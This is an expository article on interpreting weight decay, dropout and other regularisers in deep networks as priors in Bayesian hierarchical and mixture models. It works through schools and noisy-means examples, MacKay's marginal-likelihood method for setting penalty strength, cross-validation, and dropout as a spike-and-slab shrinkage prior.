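# Regularised deep networks as Bayesian hierarchical and mixture models: what the reading explains about generalisation

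## The proposal and the statistics behind it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a collection of examples, combines the errors into a single number (the loss), and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Neural networks are related to regression, which Nalisnick, Smyth and Tran (2023) illustrate in *A Brief Tour of Deep Learning from a Statistical Perspective* with a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Logistic regression multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and converts the totals into probabilities for the ten digits. It classifies about 92% of the test images correctly. A deep network also ends with a logistic regression, but it first passes the pixels through several layers of intermediate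 quantities, each layer a function of the one before. It typically classifies 99.7% correctly.

Such a model is meant to generalise, that is, to predict well on new cases from the same source as the training examples. Many deep networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than training examples. They can fit every example exactly, noise included, and still predict well. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) discusses this combination, now called benign overfitting. Textbook statistics, however, gives a reason to expect large models to generalise poorly. A model with too few parameters misses real structure, while one with too many also fits the noise, which will be different in new data. The usual advice was therefore to look for a size in between and to distrust any model with zero training error.

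With more weights than examples, infinitely many settings typically fit the training data perfectly, and some of them predict badly. Something besides the data must therefore lead training to a good one. Lavie and colleagues call this an inductive bias, and they remark that to a Bayesian it is a prior, a probability distribution over the possible answers before any data come in.

### A remark in a review

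A well-known statement of the Bayesian reading appears in *What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?*, a review that the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Aki Vehtari circulated in 2020 and revised the following year. Gelman and Vehtari (2021) write that "highly parameterized machine learning methods can be framed as Bayesian hierarchical models". In this framing, the penalties that practitioners add to the loss to discourage some weight settings act as hyperpriors. Gelman and Vehtari also frame unsupervised learning methods, which search for structure in data without labels, as mixture models, in which each item's group is unknown.

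Gelman and Vehtari make this remark briefly, without an argument, derivation or experiment, and they do not say that the framing explains generalisation. Their review picks out eight ideas, and it lists overparameterised models with regularisation (any device that stops a flexible model from fitting noise) separately from Bayesian multilevel, or hierarchical, models. The remark comes later, in a passage on connections among the eight, just after they relate deep learning to a form of multilevel logistic regression and just before they compare richly parameterised models to sieves, which are models that get larger as more data arrive.

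### Average scores in a hundred schools

Suppose an education department wants to know the average maths score in each of a hundred schools and has tested some pupils in each. It could use each school's own average, but the averages for small schools are based on few pupils and so vary widely. Washington Monthly's *Why the best performing schools are small schools* (2013), drawing on work by Wainer and Zwerling, describes how this puts many small schools at both the top and the bottom of the rankings. The department could instead give every school the overall average, but that would ignore any real differences between schools.

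A hierarchical model sits between the two. It assumes that the schools' true averages follow a bell curve with some centre and variance τ². That curve is the prior for any one school's true average. The centre and τ² are called hyperparameters because they determine the prior. If the department is unsure of their values, it can express that uncertainty as a further distribution, called a hyperprior.

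The estimate for each school then falls between its own average and the overall one. When the hyperparameters are known, the weight on the school's own average is τ²/(τ² + s²), where s² is the variance of the sampling error in that average. In an invented example, the overall average is 500, true school averages have a standard deviation of 20, and pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 100 around their school's average. A school with ten tested pupils and an average of 560 gets a weight of 0.29 on its own average and an estimate of 517. A school with the same average from 400 pupils gets a weight of 0.94 and an estimate of 556.

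Statisticians call this partial pooling. As Gelman (2006) points out in *Multilevel modeling as nonparametric statistics*, the department's two crude options are special cases. Infinite variance between groups gives no pooling, and zero variance gives complete pooling. The hierarchical version is attractive because nobody has to guess how much to pool. Data from a hundred schools provide a good deal of information about how much schools differ, so the model can estimate the strength of the pull along with the value for each school.

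The example also shows why a raw count of parameters can be misleading. There are a hundred school averages to estimate, but with ten pupils per school each average counts as 0.29 of a free parameter, so the effective number of parameters is about 29. This number grows with the data, reaching about 94 with 400 pupils per school, even though the form of the model stays the same.

The school example becomes a mixture model if there are two kinds of school, selective and ordinary, and we don't know which schools are which. In this version, the true averages of ordinary schools centre on 480 and those of selective schools on 560, each with a standard deviation of 20, and one school in five is selective. A large school with a true average of 540 then has a 93% probability of being selective. An average of 520, halfway between the centres, is equally likely for either kind, so the probability stays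 at one in five. The posterior probability that a given component of the mixture produced a given item is called that component's responsibility for the item.

In a network, the weights take the place of the school averages, but the analogy is inexact in two ways. First, a commenter on Gelman's blog post *Neural nets vs. regression models* (2019) observed that machine-learning researchers tend to shrink estimates towards zero to avoid overfitting, whereas a hierarchical model pulls them towards a population average. Second, Gelman and Vehtari's wording skips a level of the hierarchy. A penalty on the weights corresponds to a prior on the weights, while a hyperprior applies to the strength of the penalty, which practitioners commonly fix in advance or choose by trial and error.

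### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

Deep-learning researchers and statisticians use the word "hierarchical" differently, which causes more confusion than the mathematics does. Deep-learning researchers often mean that the output of each layer is the input to the next and so sets the next layer's mean. Polson and Sokolov (2017), in *Deep Learning*, use the word in this way when they write of "hierarchical abstract layers of latent variables" and describe a network as a stack of generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. The statistician with the hundred schools means that the parameters of a prior have priors of their own, and that the upper level governs how widely the quantities below it may vary.

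One formula has room for both. Dunlop, Girolami and colleagues (2017), in *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?*, study chains of random functions in which each function is Gaussian given the one before:

$$u_{n+1}\mid u_n \sim N\big(m(u_n),\, C(u_n)\big)$$

The earlier function may set the mean m of the next, its covariance C, or both. The levels behave like layers when it sets the mean and like stacked priors when it sets the covariance. The two cases are not fully distinct, because feeding the output of one random function into another can also be rewritten as a change in the second one's covariance. Adding levels does not always make the model more flexible. Dunlop and colleagues prove that a long enough chain of functions composed in this way produces nearly constant functions, unless each level is wide or also receives the original input.

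An ordinary network has no random functions in it. Nalisnick and colleagues say that statisticians build complex models out of random variables, while deep-learning researchers mostly use deterministic functions. Once a network's weights and input are fixed, the values in every hidden layer are fixed too, so the layers are not a stack of distributions. Depth alone therefore doesn't make a network hierarchical in the sense of the schools example. A one-layer regression with a hyperprior on τ² is hierarchical, whereas a hundred-layer network with a fixed amount of weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero at each training step, has a prior with a single level.

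A model can have both structures. *Wahkon* (2026) describes a deep network of random functions in which every layer has its own prior variance, and a smaller variance shrinks that layer's functions more strongly towards zero. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a network prior with a suitable hyperprior on its scale has the best possible worst-case guarantee. A prior with a fixed scale lacks that guarantee. However, a worst-case guarantee does not imply good predictions on images or text.

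### Defenders

Gelman is interested in the comparison more because of how models grow than because of their layers. In *Multilevel modeling as nonparametric statistics* he argues that hierarchical models are in effect nonparametric: they pull the estimates towards a curve of fixed form, but strong enough data can move the estimates into any pattern. In *Neural nets vs. regression models* he calls neural networks a special case of statistical models, "typically Bayesian hierarchical logistic regression with latent parameters", with the large qualification that the posterior (the distribution over weights once the data are in) generally has many separate peaks. Nobody can explore all of it, so people use approximations and judge them by how well they predict.

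In *Generalized linear neural network models* (2025), Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter showed how to replace the linear part of a regression with a network and leave the rest of the Bayesian machinery alone. A commenter under the post, evidently Gelman, agreed that regularised networks have the "unfolding flower" property, meaning that the effective size of the model increases as more data enter the fit, as it did in the schools example, from 29 parameters to 94. Another commenter objected that training on small random batches of data does much of the regularising in practice and usually works better than an explicit penalty. Carpenter agreed that he had passed over many differences to bring out the common structure. The objection matters because, if the useful preference comes from the training algorithm, a prior derived from the penalty does not describe it.

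Polson and Sokolov give the most explicit version for deep networks. They write the loss as a negative log-likelihood and the penalty as a negative log-prior. It follows algebraically that training seeks the MAP estimate, the single most probable setting of the weights. However, their hierarchy is the stack of layers, and the prior in their formula needs only one level, so their equations do not establish the schools-like model that Gelman and Vehtari's sentence suggests. Many statisticians would also hesitate to call the procedure fully Bayesian, since it keeps one setting of the weights and discards the rest of the posterior.

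Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes a broader case, probably the strongest recent one, that a model can be as flexible as one likes if it has a soft preference for simple solutions. His example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that rises steeply with the order of each term. On data with simple structure, the penalty on the high-order terms outweighs the improvement in fit, so the fitted curve is simple. The same polynomial fits pure noise exactly. Deep networks seemed odd because they too can overfit but mostly don't on structured data.

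Wilson's argument depends on the form of the penalty. He notes that under a prior that treats all coefficients alike, the counterpart of ordinary weight decay, a high-order polynomial is unlikely to have produced real data. His example therefore supports priors in general, but not weight decay in particular. He also allows the preference for some functions over others to come from a network's architecture, and he plays down the training algorithm, citing experiments in which full-batch training did nearly as well as training on small batches. He is defending a prior over functions, and most of that prior may have nothing to do with the penalty term.

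### Barak's objection

In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that describing deep learning as fitting a model leaves out what is essential. He accepts that the description matches the equations and the code, since a training script does minimise a loss plus, perhaps, a penalty. But to him the resulting systems seem to behave more like a student learning a skill.

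Barak's main example is self-supervised learning. A network first trains on unlabelled data, for instance by filling in missing parts of an image, and a simple linear classifier then learns the actual task from the network's internal representation. The network does the hard part of the learning before any labels appear, and its representation is useful for many tasks that nobody specified during training. Diverse data help, and the exact choice of loss function matters less than a statistician would expect. Barak argues that ordinary supervised training works similarly internally. He cites experiments in which he and his co-authors joined the early layers of a self-supervised network to the late layers of a supervised one with little drop in accuracy.

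Barak also argues that deep networks are special because they are big in absolute terms, not because they are overparameterised. He says large language models usually have training sets that are larger still. Wilson, who disagrees with Barak about nearly everything else here, also says that many language models are not overparameterised. If they are right, even a successful explanation of why models with more weights than data predict well covers only part of deep learning.

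Barak limits his criticism to classical statistics as textbooks present it, claims no full theory of his own, and calls the student metaphor imperfect too. Hierarchical models weaken part of his contrast between classical model-fitting, where he says a mixture of data sources makes learning harder, and deep learning, where he says it helps. Partial pooling is a statistical method designed to let data from ninety-nine schools improve the estimate for the hundredth. His objection about representations survives. A bell curve over individual weights gives no evident reason why features learned from one task should be useful for another, and anyone who defends the hierarchical reading needs to explain why they are.

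### Three tests

A Bayesian can write down a prior for almost any penalty, so the existence of a correspondence is only weak evidence that it explains generalisation. How much it explains depends on the answers to three questions.

Some of these correspondences are algebraic identities that hold for networks of any size. Others require infinitely wide layers or replace the true posterior with a convenient approximation, and a few are resemblances that nobody has turned into equations. An approximation may still be informative, but only if we have some idea of how far real networks depart from it.

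A network can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, but only a network trained on the true labels learns anything about new images. Weight decay corresponds to the same Gaussian prior in both cases, so the correspondence alone cannot explain why only one network generalises. To explain generalisation, the Bayesian reading has to yield some quantity, computed from the training data, that differs between the two networks.

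A Bayesian quantity could correlate with test accuracy because both depend on the architecture or the training algorithm, so testing the Bayesian explanation eventually requires changing the prior and checking whether generalisation changes as predicted. If a penalty works because it encodes a sensible prior, a prior better matched to the problem should improve predictions, and removing the penalty should worsen them by roughly the amount the theory implies.

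## How a penalty becomes part of a hierarchical model

The correspondence between penalties and priors takes a few lines of algebra, which hold for a network of any size. Let $w$ stand for all the weights and $D$ for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior,

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},$$

and taking logarithms with the sign reversed turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(w\mid D) = -\log p(D\mid w) - \log p(w) + \log p(D).$$

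The first term on the right is the training loss, as long as that loss is a negative log-likelihood. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, qualifies because it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each correct label, summed over the examples. Squared error qualifies if the noise is Gaussian. The second term is the penalty. The third doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't affect which weights are best. Minimising the penalised loss therefore means looking for the MAP estimate.

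The form of the penalty fixes the form of the prior. If each of $k$ weights has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², then

$$-\log p(w) = \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_j w_j^2 + \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi\tau^2).$$

The sum of squares is the squared penalty. The other term is constant while τ² is fixed, so most derivations drop it, but it matters a great deal once τ² is unknown. In *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives*, Lakhani and Pienaar (2025) write out the proof for a network with one output and Gaussian noise. In that setting, the strength of the penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, so the same penalty can correspond to a broad prior and noisy data or a narrow prior and clean data.

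A penalty on absolute values corresponds to a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|w|/b}$ and has a sharp peak at zero. Training with this penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, because the penalty's gradient stays the same size as a weight shrinks, whereas the gradient of a squared penalty shrinks with the weight. The Laplace prior and the resulting posterior both give zero probability to a weight being exactly zero, so even in this simple case the MAP estimate, with its many zeros, is unlike a typical draw from the posterior.

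*A Statistical View of Deep Learning (V)* lists further pairs of priors and penalties, including a Cauchy prior with a logarithmic penalty. Nearly any penalty $R(w)$ has a matching prior proportional to $e^{-R(w)}$. This function only needs a finite integral, so that it can be scaled into a probability distribution.

### Reading a prior off a weight-decay setting

Deep-learning code usually averages the loss over the $n$ training examples instead of adding it up. With the common convention for weight decay, the objective is

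$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy on example $i$. Multiplying by $n$ recovers the negative log posterior, and comparing the two squared terms gives λ = 1/(nτ²). A setting of λ = 0.0005 with 50,000 training images therefore implies τ² = 0.04, a prior standard deviation of 0.2. Someone who held this prior would expect about 95% of the weights to lie between −0.4 and 0.4.

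The implied standard deviation depends on whether the penalty includes a factor of one half. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) leaves it out, so the penalty multiplies the weights by 1 − 2ηλ at each training step, where η is the learning rate, or step size. Under that convention, the same value of 0.0005 implies a standard deviation of 0.14.

A prior should describe beliefs held before seeing the data, so it shouldn't depend on the amount of data. To keep the prior fixed, λ must fall as 1/n. A practitioner who copies λ = 0.0005 from a problem with 50,000 images to one with 500,000 narrows the prior standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.06, probably without meaning to. Keeping the original prior would require λ = 0.00005.

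### Fixed strengths and unknown strengths

The model so far is not hierarchical. A script that sets λ = 0.0005 fixes τ at 0.2, so its penalty is a prior and not, as Gelman and Vehtari put it, a hyperprior. The model becomes hierarchical when τ² is unknown and the analyst either learns it from the data or averages over it. In his lecture slides *Bayesian Inference*, Tipping says that integrating over unknown quantities is what distinguishes Bayesian methods from classical ones. He warns against concluding from the match between MAP estimates and penalised fits that Bayesian methods merely reinterpret classical ones.

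Averaging over τ² changes the penalty. Suppose that each weight has its own precision α = 1/τ², and that α follows a Gamma distribution (a flexible distribution on positive numbers) with shape $a$ and rate $b$. Then

$$\int_0^\infty N(w\mid 0, 1/\alpha)\,\mathrm{Gamma}(\alpha\mid a,b)\,d\alpha \;\propto\; \left(1+\frac{w^2}{2b}\right)^{-(a+1/2)}.$$

This is a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom, and the matching penalty is $(a+\tfrac12)\log(1+w^2/2b)$. It behaves like a squared penalty near zero but grows only logarithmically for large weights. With $a=b=\tfrac12$, the Cauchy case, the penalty is $\log(1+w^2)$, and at $w=10$ it pulls a weight towards zero with about a hundredth of the force of the squared penalty $w^2$. A model with this prior can therefore have a few very large weights without adding much to the total penalty.

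The Gamma case belongs to a large family of priors in which the unknowns are Gaussian and their random variances follow a generalised gamma distribution. This family can express most standard priors for sparse or outlier-resistant estimates. *Sample continuation in Bayesian hierarchical model via variational inference* (2026) uses it for problems such as locating brain activity from electrical and magnetic recordings. As one shape parameter goes to zero, the MAP estimate becomes an ordinary fit with a penalty on the $p$-th powers of the unknowns.

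It follows that a penalty formula on its own cannot reveal whether a model is hierarchical. The penalty $\log(1+w^2)$ could come from a single-level Cauchy prior or from a Gaussian prior with a random precision, and the resulting posterior over the weights is the same. If every weight has an independent precision, there is also no partial pooling, since a large value for one weight has no bearing on how strongly the model shrinks another. Pooling requires weights to share a scale. When all $k$ weights share one precision, averaging over it gives the penalty

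$$\left(a+\frac{k}{2}\right)\log\left(b+\frac12\sum_j w_j^2\right),$$

and now the pull on each weight depends on the size of all the others, much as the spread among a hundred schools governs how far the estimate for each one moves. Networks can also share scales within smaller groups of weights, an arrangement that connects the hierarchical reading to dropout.

### A hundred noisy means

Suppose we measure 100 quantities once each, with noise of variance 1, and the squares of the measurements add up to 200. We model each measurement $y_i$ as a true value $\theta_i$ plus noise, and the true values as draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². This is the schools problem with the overall average known to be zero. The model has one parameter for every observation, so without a penalty it fits the data perfectly.

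To estimate τ², we average over the unknown true values. Each measurement is then the sum of two independent Gaussian quantities and has variance 1 + τ². The probability of all hundred measurements, as a function of τ², is the marginal likelihood:

$$p(y\mid\tau^2)=\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\tau^2)\,d\theta = \big[2\pi(1+\tau^2)\big]^{-50}\exp\!\left(-\frac{100}{1+\tau^2}\right).$$

The marginal likelihood is largest where 1 + τ² equals the average squared measurement, which is 2. The estimate of τ² is therefore 1, the weight on each measurement is τ²/(τ² + 1) = ½, and the effective number of parameters is 100 × ½ = 50.

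Halving every measurement also halves the total expected squared error, from 100 to 50. Without halving, each of the 100 measurements has an expected squared error of 1. Halving cuts the squared error from noise to a quarter, or 25. It also biases the estimates toward zero, and the squared bias adds another 25 because the true values have an average square of about 1. Estimating τ² from the same measurements raises the total only slightly, to about 51.

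If the measurements had been pure noise, their squares would have added up to about 100, the estimate of τ² would have been close to zero, and the model would have shrunk nearly all the estimates close to zero. The most promising feature of the hierarchical reading for explaining generalisation is that it learns the penalty strength from the data. Unlike a fixed λ, the learned strength and the marginal likelihood that comes with it can differ between real and random labels.

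The better estimates in the example fit the data worse, raising the sum of squared residuals from 0 to 50. The example explains why giving up an exact fit can improve estimates, but not why many deep networks predict well despite fitting their training examples exactly.

### Why τ can't simply join the optimisation

Anyone used to training networks will be tempted to skip the integral and treat τ as one more number to optimise along with the hundred means. The negative logarithm of the joint density, apart from constants, is

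$$\frac12\sum_i (y_i-\theta_i)^2+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_i\theta_i^2+100\log\tau.$$

If every $\theta_i$ is zero, the first term is 100 and the second vanishes, so the last term takes the whole expression to minus infinity as τ approaches zero. The density therefore grows without bound at a solution that attributes all the measurements to noise. There is no smaller peak at a sensible value of τ for an optimiser to find, because that would require the squared measurements to add up to more than 400.

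Almost none of the probability is near this solution, because the density is enormous only in a tiny region. With the means at their best values for each τ, the joint density is more than 10⁷⁸ times higher at τ = 0.1 than at τ = 1. But once we average over the means, the measurements are nearly three million times less probable at τ = 0.1 than at τ = 1.

The problem is general. The user's guide to Stan, a Bayesian modelling program, describes it on the page *Hierarchical priors* for an ordinary regression with a hyperprior on τ. *Hierarchical Models for Relational Event Sequences* (2012) reports it for models of sequences of interactions, where scale parameters informed by little data went to zero even though little of the posterior lay there. The paper calls this behaviour common but underappreciated. The guide suggests a gamma prior that vanishes at τ = 0, following Chung, Rabe-Hesketh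 and colleagues in *A non-degenerate estimator for hierarchical variance parameters via penalized likelihood estimation*. But Chung and colleagues use the prior after averaging out the lower-level parameters. It would not fix the joint maximum here, because the density grows like $\tau^{-100}$ as τ approaches 0 and a gamma prior with shape 2 offsets only one of those hundred powers.

The joint maximum also depends on how we write the model. Let $\theta_i=\tau z_i$, where each $z_i$ has a standard Gaussian prior. The model and its predictions are the same as before, but the term 100 log τ disappears. The joint maximum now sends τ to infinity and leaves every measurement unshrunk, whereas in the original version it pooled them completely. *Hyperparameter Estimation in Bayesian MAP Estimation* (2019) traces such disagreements to a log-determinant term that appears in one way of writing a hierarchical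 model and not in the other. The marginal likelihood is the same for both versions, because the value of an integral doesn't depend on how we label the quantities inside it.

The second failure, more familiar in deep learning, is that minimising the ordinary training loss over the penalty strength λ always gives zero, whatever the data. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025) point this out in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*. Any positive penalty can only add to the loss, so people who train networks choose λ by other means.

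### MacKay's method for setting weight decay

In the early 1990s the physicist David MacKay adapted a solution that Stephen Gull and John Skilling had developed for image reconstruction. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), averages over the weights and then chooses the τ² with the highest marginal likelihood. For a linear model with Gaussian noise the average is exact. For a network, one fits a Gaussian to the posterior around a good setting $\hat w$, which gives

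$$\log p(D\mid\tau^2)\approx \log p(D\mid\hat w)-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_j\hat w_j^2-\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{k}\log(1+\tau^2h_a).$$

The numbers $h_a$ measure how sharply the loss curves along each of $k$ perpendicular directions in weight space, and so how tightly the data constrain the weights in that direction. The first term rewards a good fit. The second penalises weights that are large relative to the prior. The last penalises flexibility, and this penalty grows with τ² because a broad prior spreads probability over many data sets that never occurred. A direction with $h_a=0$, in which the data don't constrain the weights, adds nothing to this penalty. So in principle a network can have any number of surplus weights without a lower marginal likelihood.

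Setting the slope of this expression to zero yields a pair of updates. The effective number of parameters is

$$\gamma=\sum_{a=1}^{k}\frac{h_a}{h_a+1/\tau^2},$$

in which each direction counts as a number between 0 and 1. The new variances are then

$$\tau^2=\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_j\hat w_j^2,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{n-\gamma}\sum_i(\text{residual}_i)^2,$$

where σ² is the noise variance. One refits the weights with the new values, recomputes γ and repeats until nothing changes. Both formulas are ordinary estimates of a variance with a corrected count in the denominator. The data determine only γ of the weights, and fitting them uses up γ of the $n$ observations.

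For the hundred means, every $h_a$ is 1. Starting from τ² = 4, the updates give 1.6, 1.23 and 1.10, and converge to 1. If we omit the correction to the count and divide the squared weights by their actual number, 100, instead of by γ, the updates give 1.28, 0.63, 0.30 and 0.11, and converge to 0.

Doing the integrals in a different order also produces that faulty sequence. In *Hyperparameters* (1996), MacKay compares his procedure with other researchers' alternative, which averages over the hyperparameter first and then maximises over the weights. With a hyperprior that is flat in log τ, the alternative estimates τ² as the sum of squared weights divided by $k$, so surplus weights count in full. This happens even though the alternative sounds more Bayesian, since its logarithmic penalty comes from the exact prior with no approximation.

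MacKay's illustration uses four widgets with measurements of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, noise of variance 1, and a hyperprior that is flat in log τ between τ = 0.1 and τ = 10. The two methods nearly agree, with estimates of about 2.8 in magnitude for the larger pair and 2.4 or 2.5 for the smaller. MacKay then adds four unmeasured widgets, which provide no information about the first four. The marginal-likelihood estimates don't change, but the alternative method's estimates fall to 0.040 and 0.035 in magnitude, with error bars of only 0.11.

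Overparameterised networks have many weights that the data barely constrain, like the unmeasured widgets in MacKay's example. He points out that pruning weights the penalty has already set to zero shouldn't change the best amount of weight decay, but under the alternative method it does. He attributes this to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In 1,000 dimensions, 90% of the probability of a standard Gaussian lies in a shell of radius 31.6 and thickness 2.8, although the density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times higher than in the shell. Because a point of maximum density can be wholly unrepresentative, he advises averaging over as many quantities as possible and maximising over only a few. Networks usually have millions of weights and a handful of hyperparameters, so his advice implies averaging over the weights.

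The Student-t penalty comes from averaging over the precision, which gives the correct prior. The problem arises if standard training then takes the single most probable weight setting under this penalty, because all the weights share its scale.

MacKay's method chooses the prior after looking at the data, and he says in *Bayesian Interpolation* that this bothered him when he first heard the method explained. He answers that the real prior is the whole collection of Gaussians with different values of τ², weighted by the hyperprior, and that a proper analysis would average over all of them. Picking the best one is a good approximation if the data confine τ² to a narrow range and the predictions change little within it. He gives the uncertainty in log τ² as roughly $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$ and thinks that a γ as low as 3 is often enough. For the hundred means, the formula gives 0.20. The exact figure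 is 0.28, because the formula assumes that the data determine most directions either well or hardly at all, and here they half determine every one. Either way, τ² is known to within about 30%, which is ample for deciding how much to shrink.

A network's posterior has many peaks, so MacKay suggests fitting a separate Gaussian, with its own τ², at each one. Finding the curvatures $h_a$ also takes a lot of computation for a model with millions of weights. The University of Toronto's lecture notes give the same updates for τ² and σ², along with a fully Bayesian alternative that samples many values of both variances and averages the predictions.

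### Tuning on held-out data

Most people who train networks instead try several values of λ, measure each trained network's error on validation data kept out of training, and keep the value with the lowest error. Lakhani and Pienaar describe this procedure as typical. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* says that a simple grid or random search is often sufficient for data sets of modest size.

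Tuning learns λ from data, so a tuned network is closer to a hierarchical model than one whose λ is fixed in advance. But tuning uses validation error, which estimates how well the fitted network predicts new cases. A hierarchical model learns λ through the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. The two criteria can favour different values of λ, and whether the marginal likelihood is a useful guide to test performance is an empirical question.

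MacKay lists several advantages of using the marginal likelihood to set the penalty. It needs no validation set, so all the data can go into training, and one can adjust the penalty while the weights are still training. The objective is less noisy than a validation score, and its gradient lets one set many penalty strengths at once, whereas a grid search becomes impractical beyond a few. An example in *Bayesian Interpolation* supports the point about noise. The marginal likelihood gave a clear best value for the penalty strength of about 2.5, with a range of 1.3 to 5.0. Two separate test sets, each more than twice the size of the training data, had their lowest errors at more widely scattered values.

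The hundred means are an extreme case in which leave-one-out cross-validation gives no information about λ. The method removes each observation in turn, refits the model and predicts the missing observation. Each mean has only one measurement, so removing it makes the penalised fit predict zero for any λ, and the squared errors always add up to 200. Tew, Boley and Schmidt (2023) use this problem in *Bayes beats Cross Validation* to show that the hierarchical estimate can work well where cross-validation fails, because the hierarchical model links the means through their common variance.

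Their own method for linear regression places a hyperprior on τ and alternates between computing the expected sum of squared coefficients under the current posterior and using that sum to update τ². The expected sum includes the posterior variances as well as the squared estimates. In the hundred-means problem, each of these adds up to 50, and dividing their total by 100 gives τ² = 1. MacKay's method gives the same answer by dividing 50 by γ.

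In Tew and colleagues' simulations with 100 predictors, each nonzero in only one case in a hundred, this method estimated the coefficients more accurately than leave-one-out when data were scarce. With more data the two were almost equally accurate, though the Bayesian method ran much faster. Their theorem that the posterior has a single peak excludes a region around τ² = 0, where the joint density grows without bound. It also requires at least as many observations as coefficients, so it does not cover overparameterised models.

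In a simulation with 50 random draws of the coefficients, *EM algorithm for generalized Ridge regression with spatial covariates* (2022) also found that the hierarchical estimate did better, this time against ten-fold cross-validation. The paper acknowledges that this was expected, because the simulated data followed the Gaussian model that the method assumes. The advantage was smaller with non-Gaussian data but did not disappear. Results like these show that learning τ² works when the prior is about right, which is easier to ensure in a simulated regression than in a network.

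Harvey and colleagues tried to extend the idea to modern networks. They adapted networks pre-trained on a large data set to new tasks, penalising each weight's distance from its pre-trained value. As in the schools model, this prior pulls the parameters towards an informative centre rather than zero. For one network and 50,000 images, the usual grid search over penalty strengths and learning rates took 88.5 hours, while learning the penalty strengths during training took 2.2 hours. Across the image and text tasks, learning the strengths gave similar or better accuracy.

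The standard Bayesian objective did not achieve this, however. Harvey and colleagues couldn't compute the marginal likelihood, so they began with a common lower bound on its logarithm, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same variance for every weight. On 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network that maximised this bound classified only 28.6% of test images correctly. The data hardly constrain most of its weights, so the bound is highest when the shared variance is close to the prior variance, and random variation of that size in the weights that matter ruins the predictions. For a simpler regression model, they prove that the fitted variance converges to the prior variance as the number of parameters grows.

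Their remedy is to multiply the log-likelihood by the number of weights divided by the number of examples, which raised the accuracy to 87.3%. This is equivalent to counting every example that many times, and with 1,000 images and more than a million weights, the multiplier is above 1,000. The method is effective and takes little computation, but it does not choose the λ that the marginal likelihood of the stated model would select. The failure of the original bound is evidence against the single-variance approximation, not against the marginal likelihood, which nobody in this experiment calculated for the networks.

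## Dropout and grouped penalties as priors with shared scales

When all the weights in a network share one unknown variance, the model treats useful and useless hidden units alike. A finer hierarchy gives each unit a variance of its own, which applies to every weight leaving that unit. MacKay and Radford Neal developed this arrangement in the 1990s under the name automatic relevance determination. For the weight from unit $r$ to unit $j$ of the next layer, the prior is

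$$w_{rj}\sim N(0,\sigma_r^2),\qquad \sigma_r\sim p(\sigma).$$

If the data favour a σ_r close to zero, all of unit $r$'s outgoing weights shrink together and the unit stops affecting the output.

Extending the example of the hundred noisy means shows the benefit of the extra level. Suppose a layer has 100 units with 100 outgoing weights each, and we measure every weight once with noise of variance 1. The true weights have variance 20 in five units and are zero in the other 95. A model with a single variance again halves every measurement, and its total squared error is about 5,000. A model with one variance per unit keeps about 95% of each measurement in the five nonzero units and shrinks the rest almost to zero. Its total squared error is about 560, and its effective number of parameters is below 1,000, compared with 5,000 for the single-variance model.

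The model therefore learns how many units are active, and surplus units do little harm. This may be one reason large networks generalise, if real training does something similar.

### Dropout as a random scale

Dropout is a common training method that switches off a random selection of units at each training step, often half of them, by multiplying their outputs by zero. At prediction time all the units are on, usually with their weights scaled down to compensate.

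The Gaussian scale mixture connects dropout and grouped penalties to priors. It is the distribution of the product of a Gaussian value $z$ and an independent random scale ξ. If $z$ has variance σ₀², we can also sample from the mixture by drawing ξ first and then drawing from a Gaussian with variance σ₀²ξ². The Student-t and Laplace priors are both Gaussian scale mixtures.

Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2019), in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, start from a network in which the weights leaving unit $r$ share a random scale, so that $v_{rj}\sim N(0,\sigma_0^2\xi_r^2)$. They then write each weight as $v_{rj}=\xi_r w_{rj}$, where $w_{rj}$ has the fixed variance σ₀². If the unit's output is $h_r$, its contribution to unit $j$ of the next layer is

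$$h_r v_{rj} = (h_r\,\xi_r)\,w_{rj}.$$

The random scale now multiplies the unit's output in the forward pass instead of appearing in the prior. If ξ_r is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, the result is dropout. This step is exact for any depth and any activation function because it only regroups a product before the activation function is applied.

With on-off noise, the prior on a single weight is

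$$p(w)=\pi\,N(w\mid 0,\sigma_0^2)+(1-\pi)\,\delta_0(w),$$

where δ₀ puts all its probability on exactly zero. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior and use it to choose which variables belong in a regression. Other kinds of multiplicative noise correspond to other familiar priors:

| Noise on the unit's output | Distribution of the variance | Prior on each weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli (dropout) | Bernoulli | Spike-and-slab |
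| Gaussian | Chi-squared | Generalised hyperbolic |
| Rayleigh | Exponential | Laplace |
| Inverse Nakagami | Inverse gamma | Student-t |
| Half-Cauchy | No standard name | Horseshoe |

The horseshoe prior in the last row has an infinitely high peak at zero and very heavy tails, so it shrinks most weights strongly towards zero but barely shrinks a few large ones.

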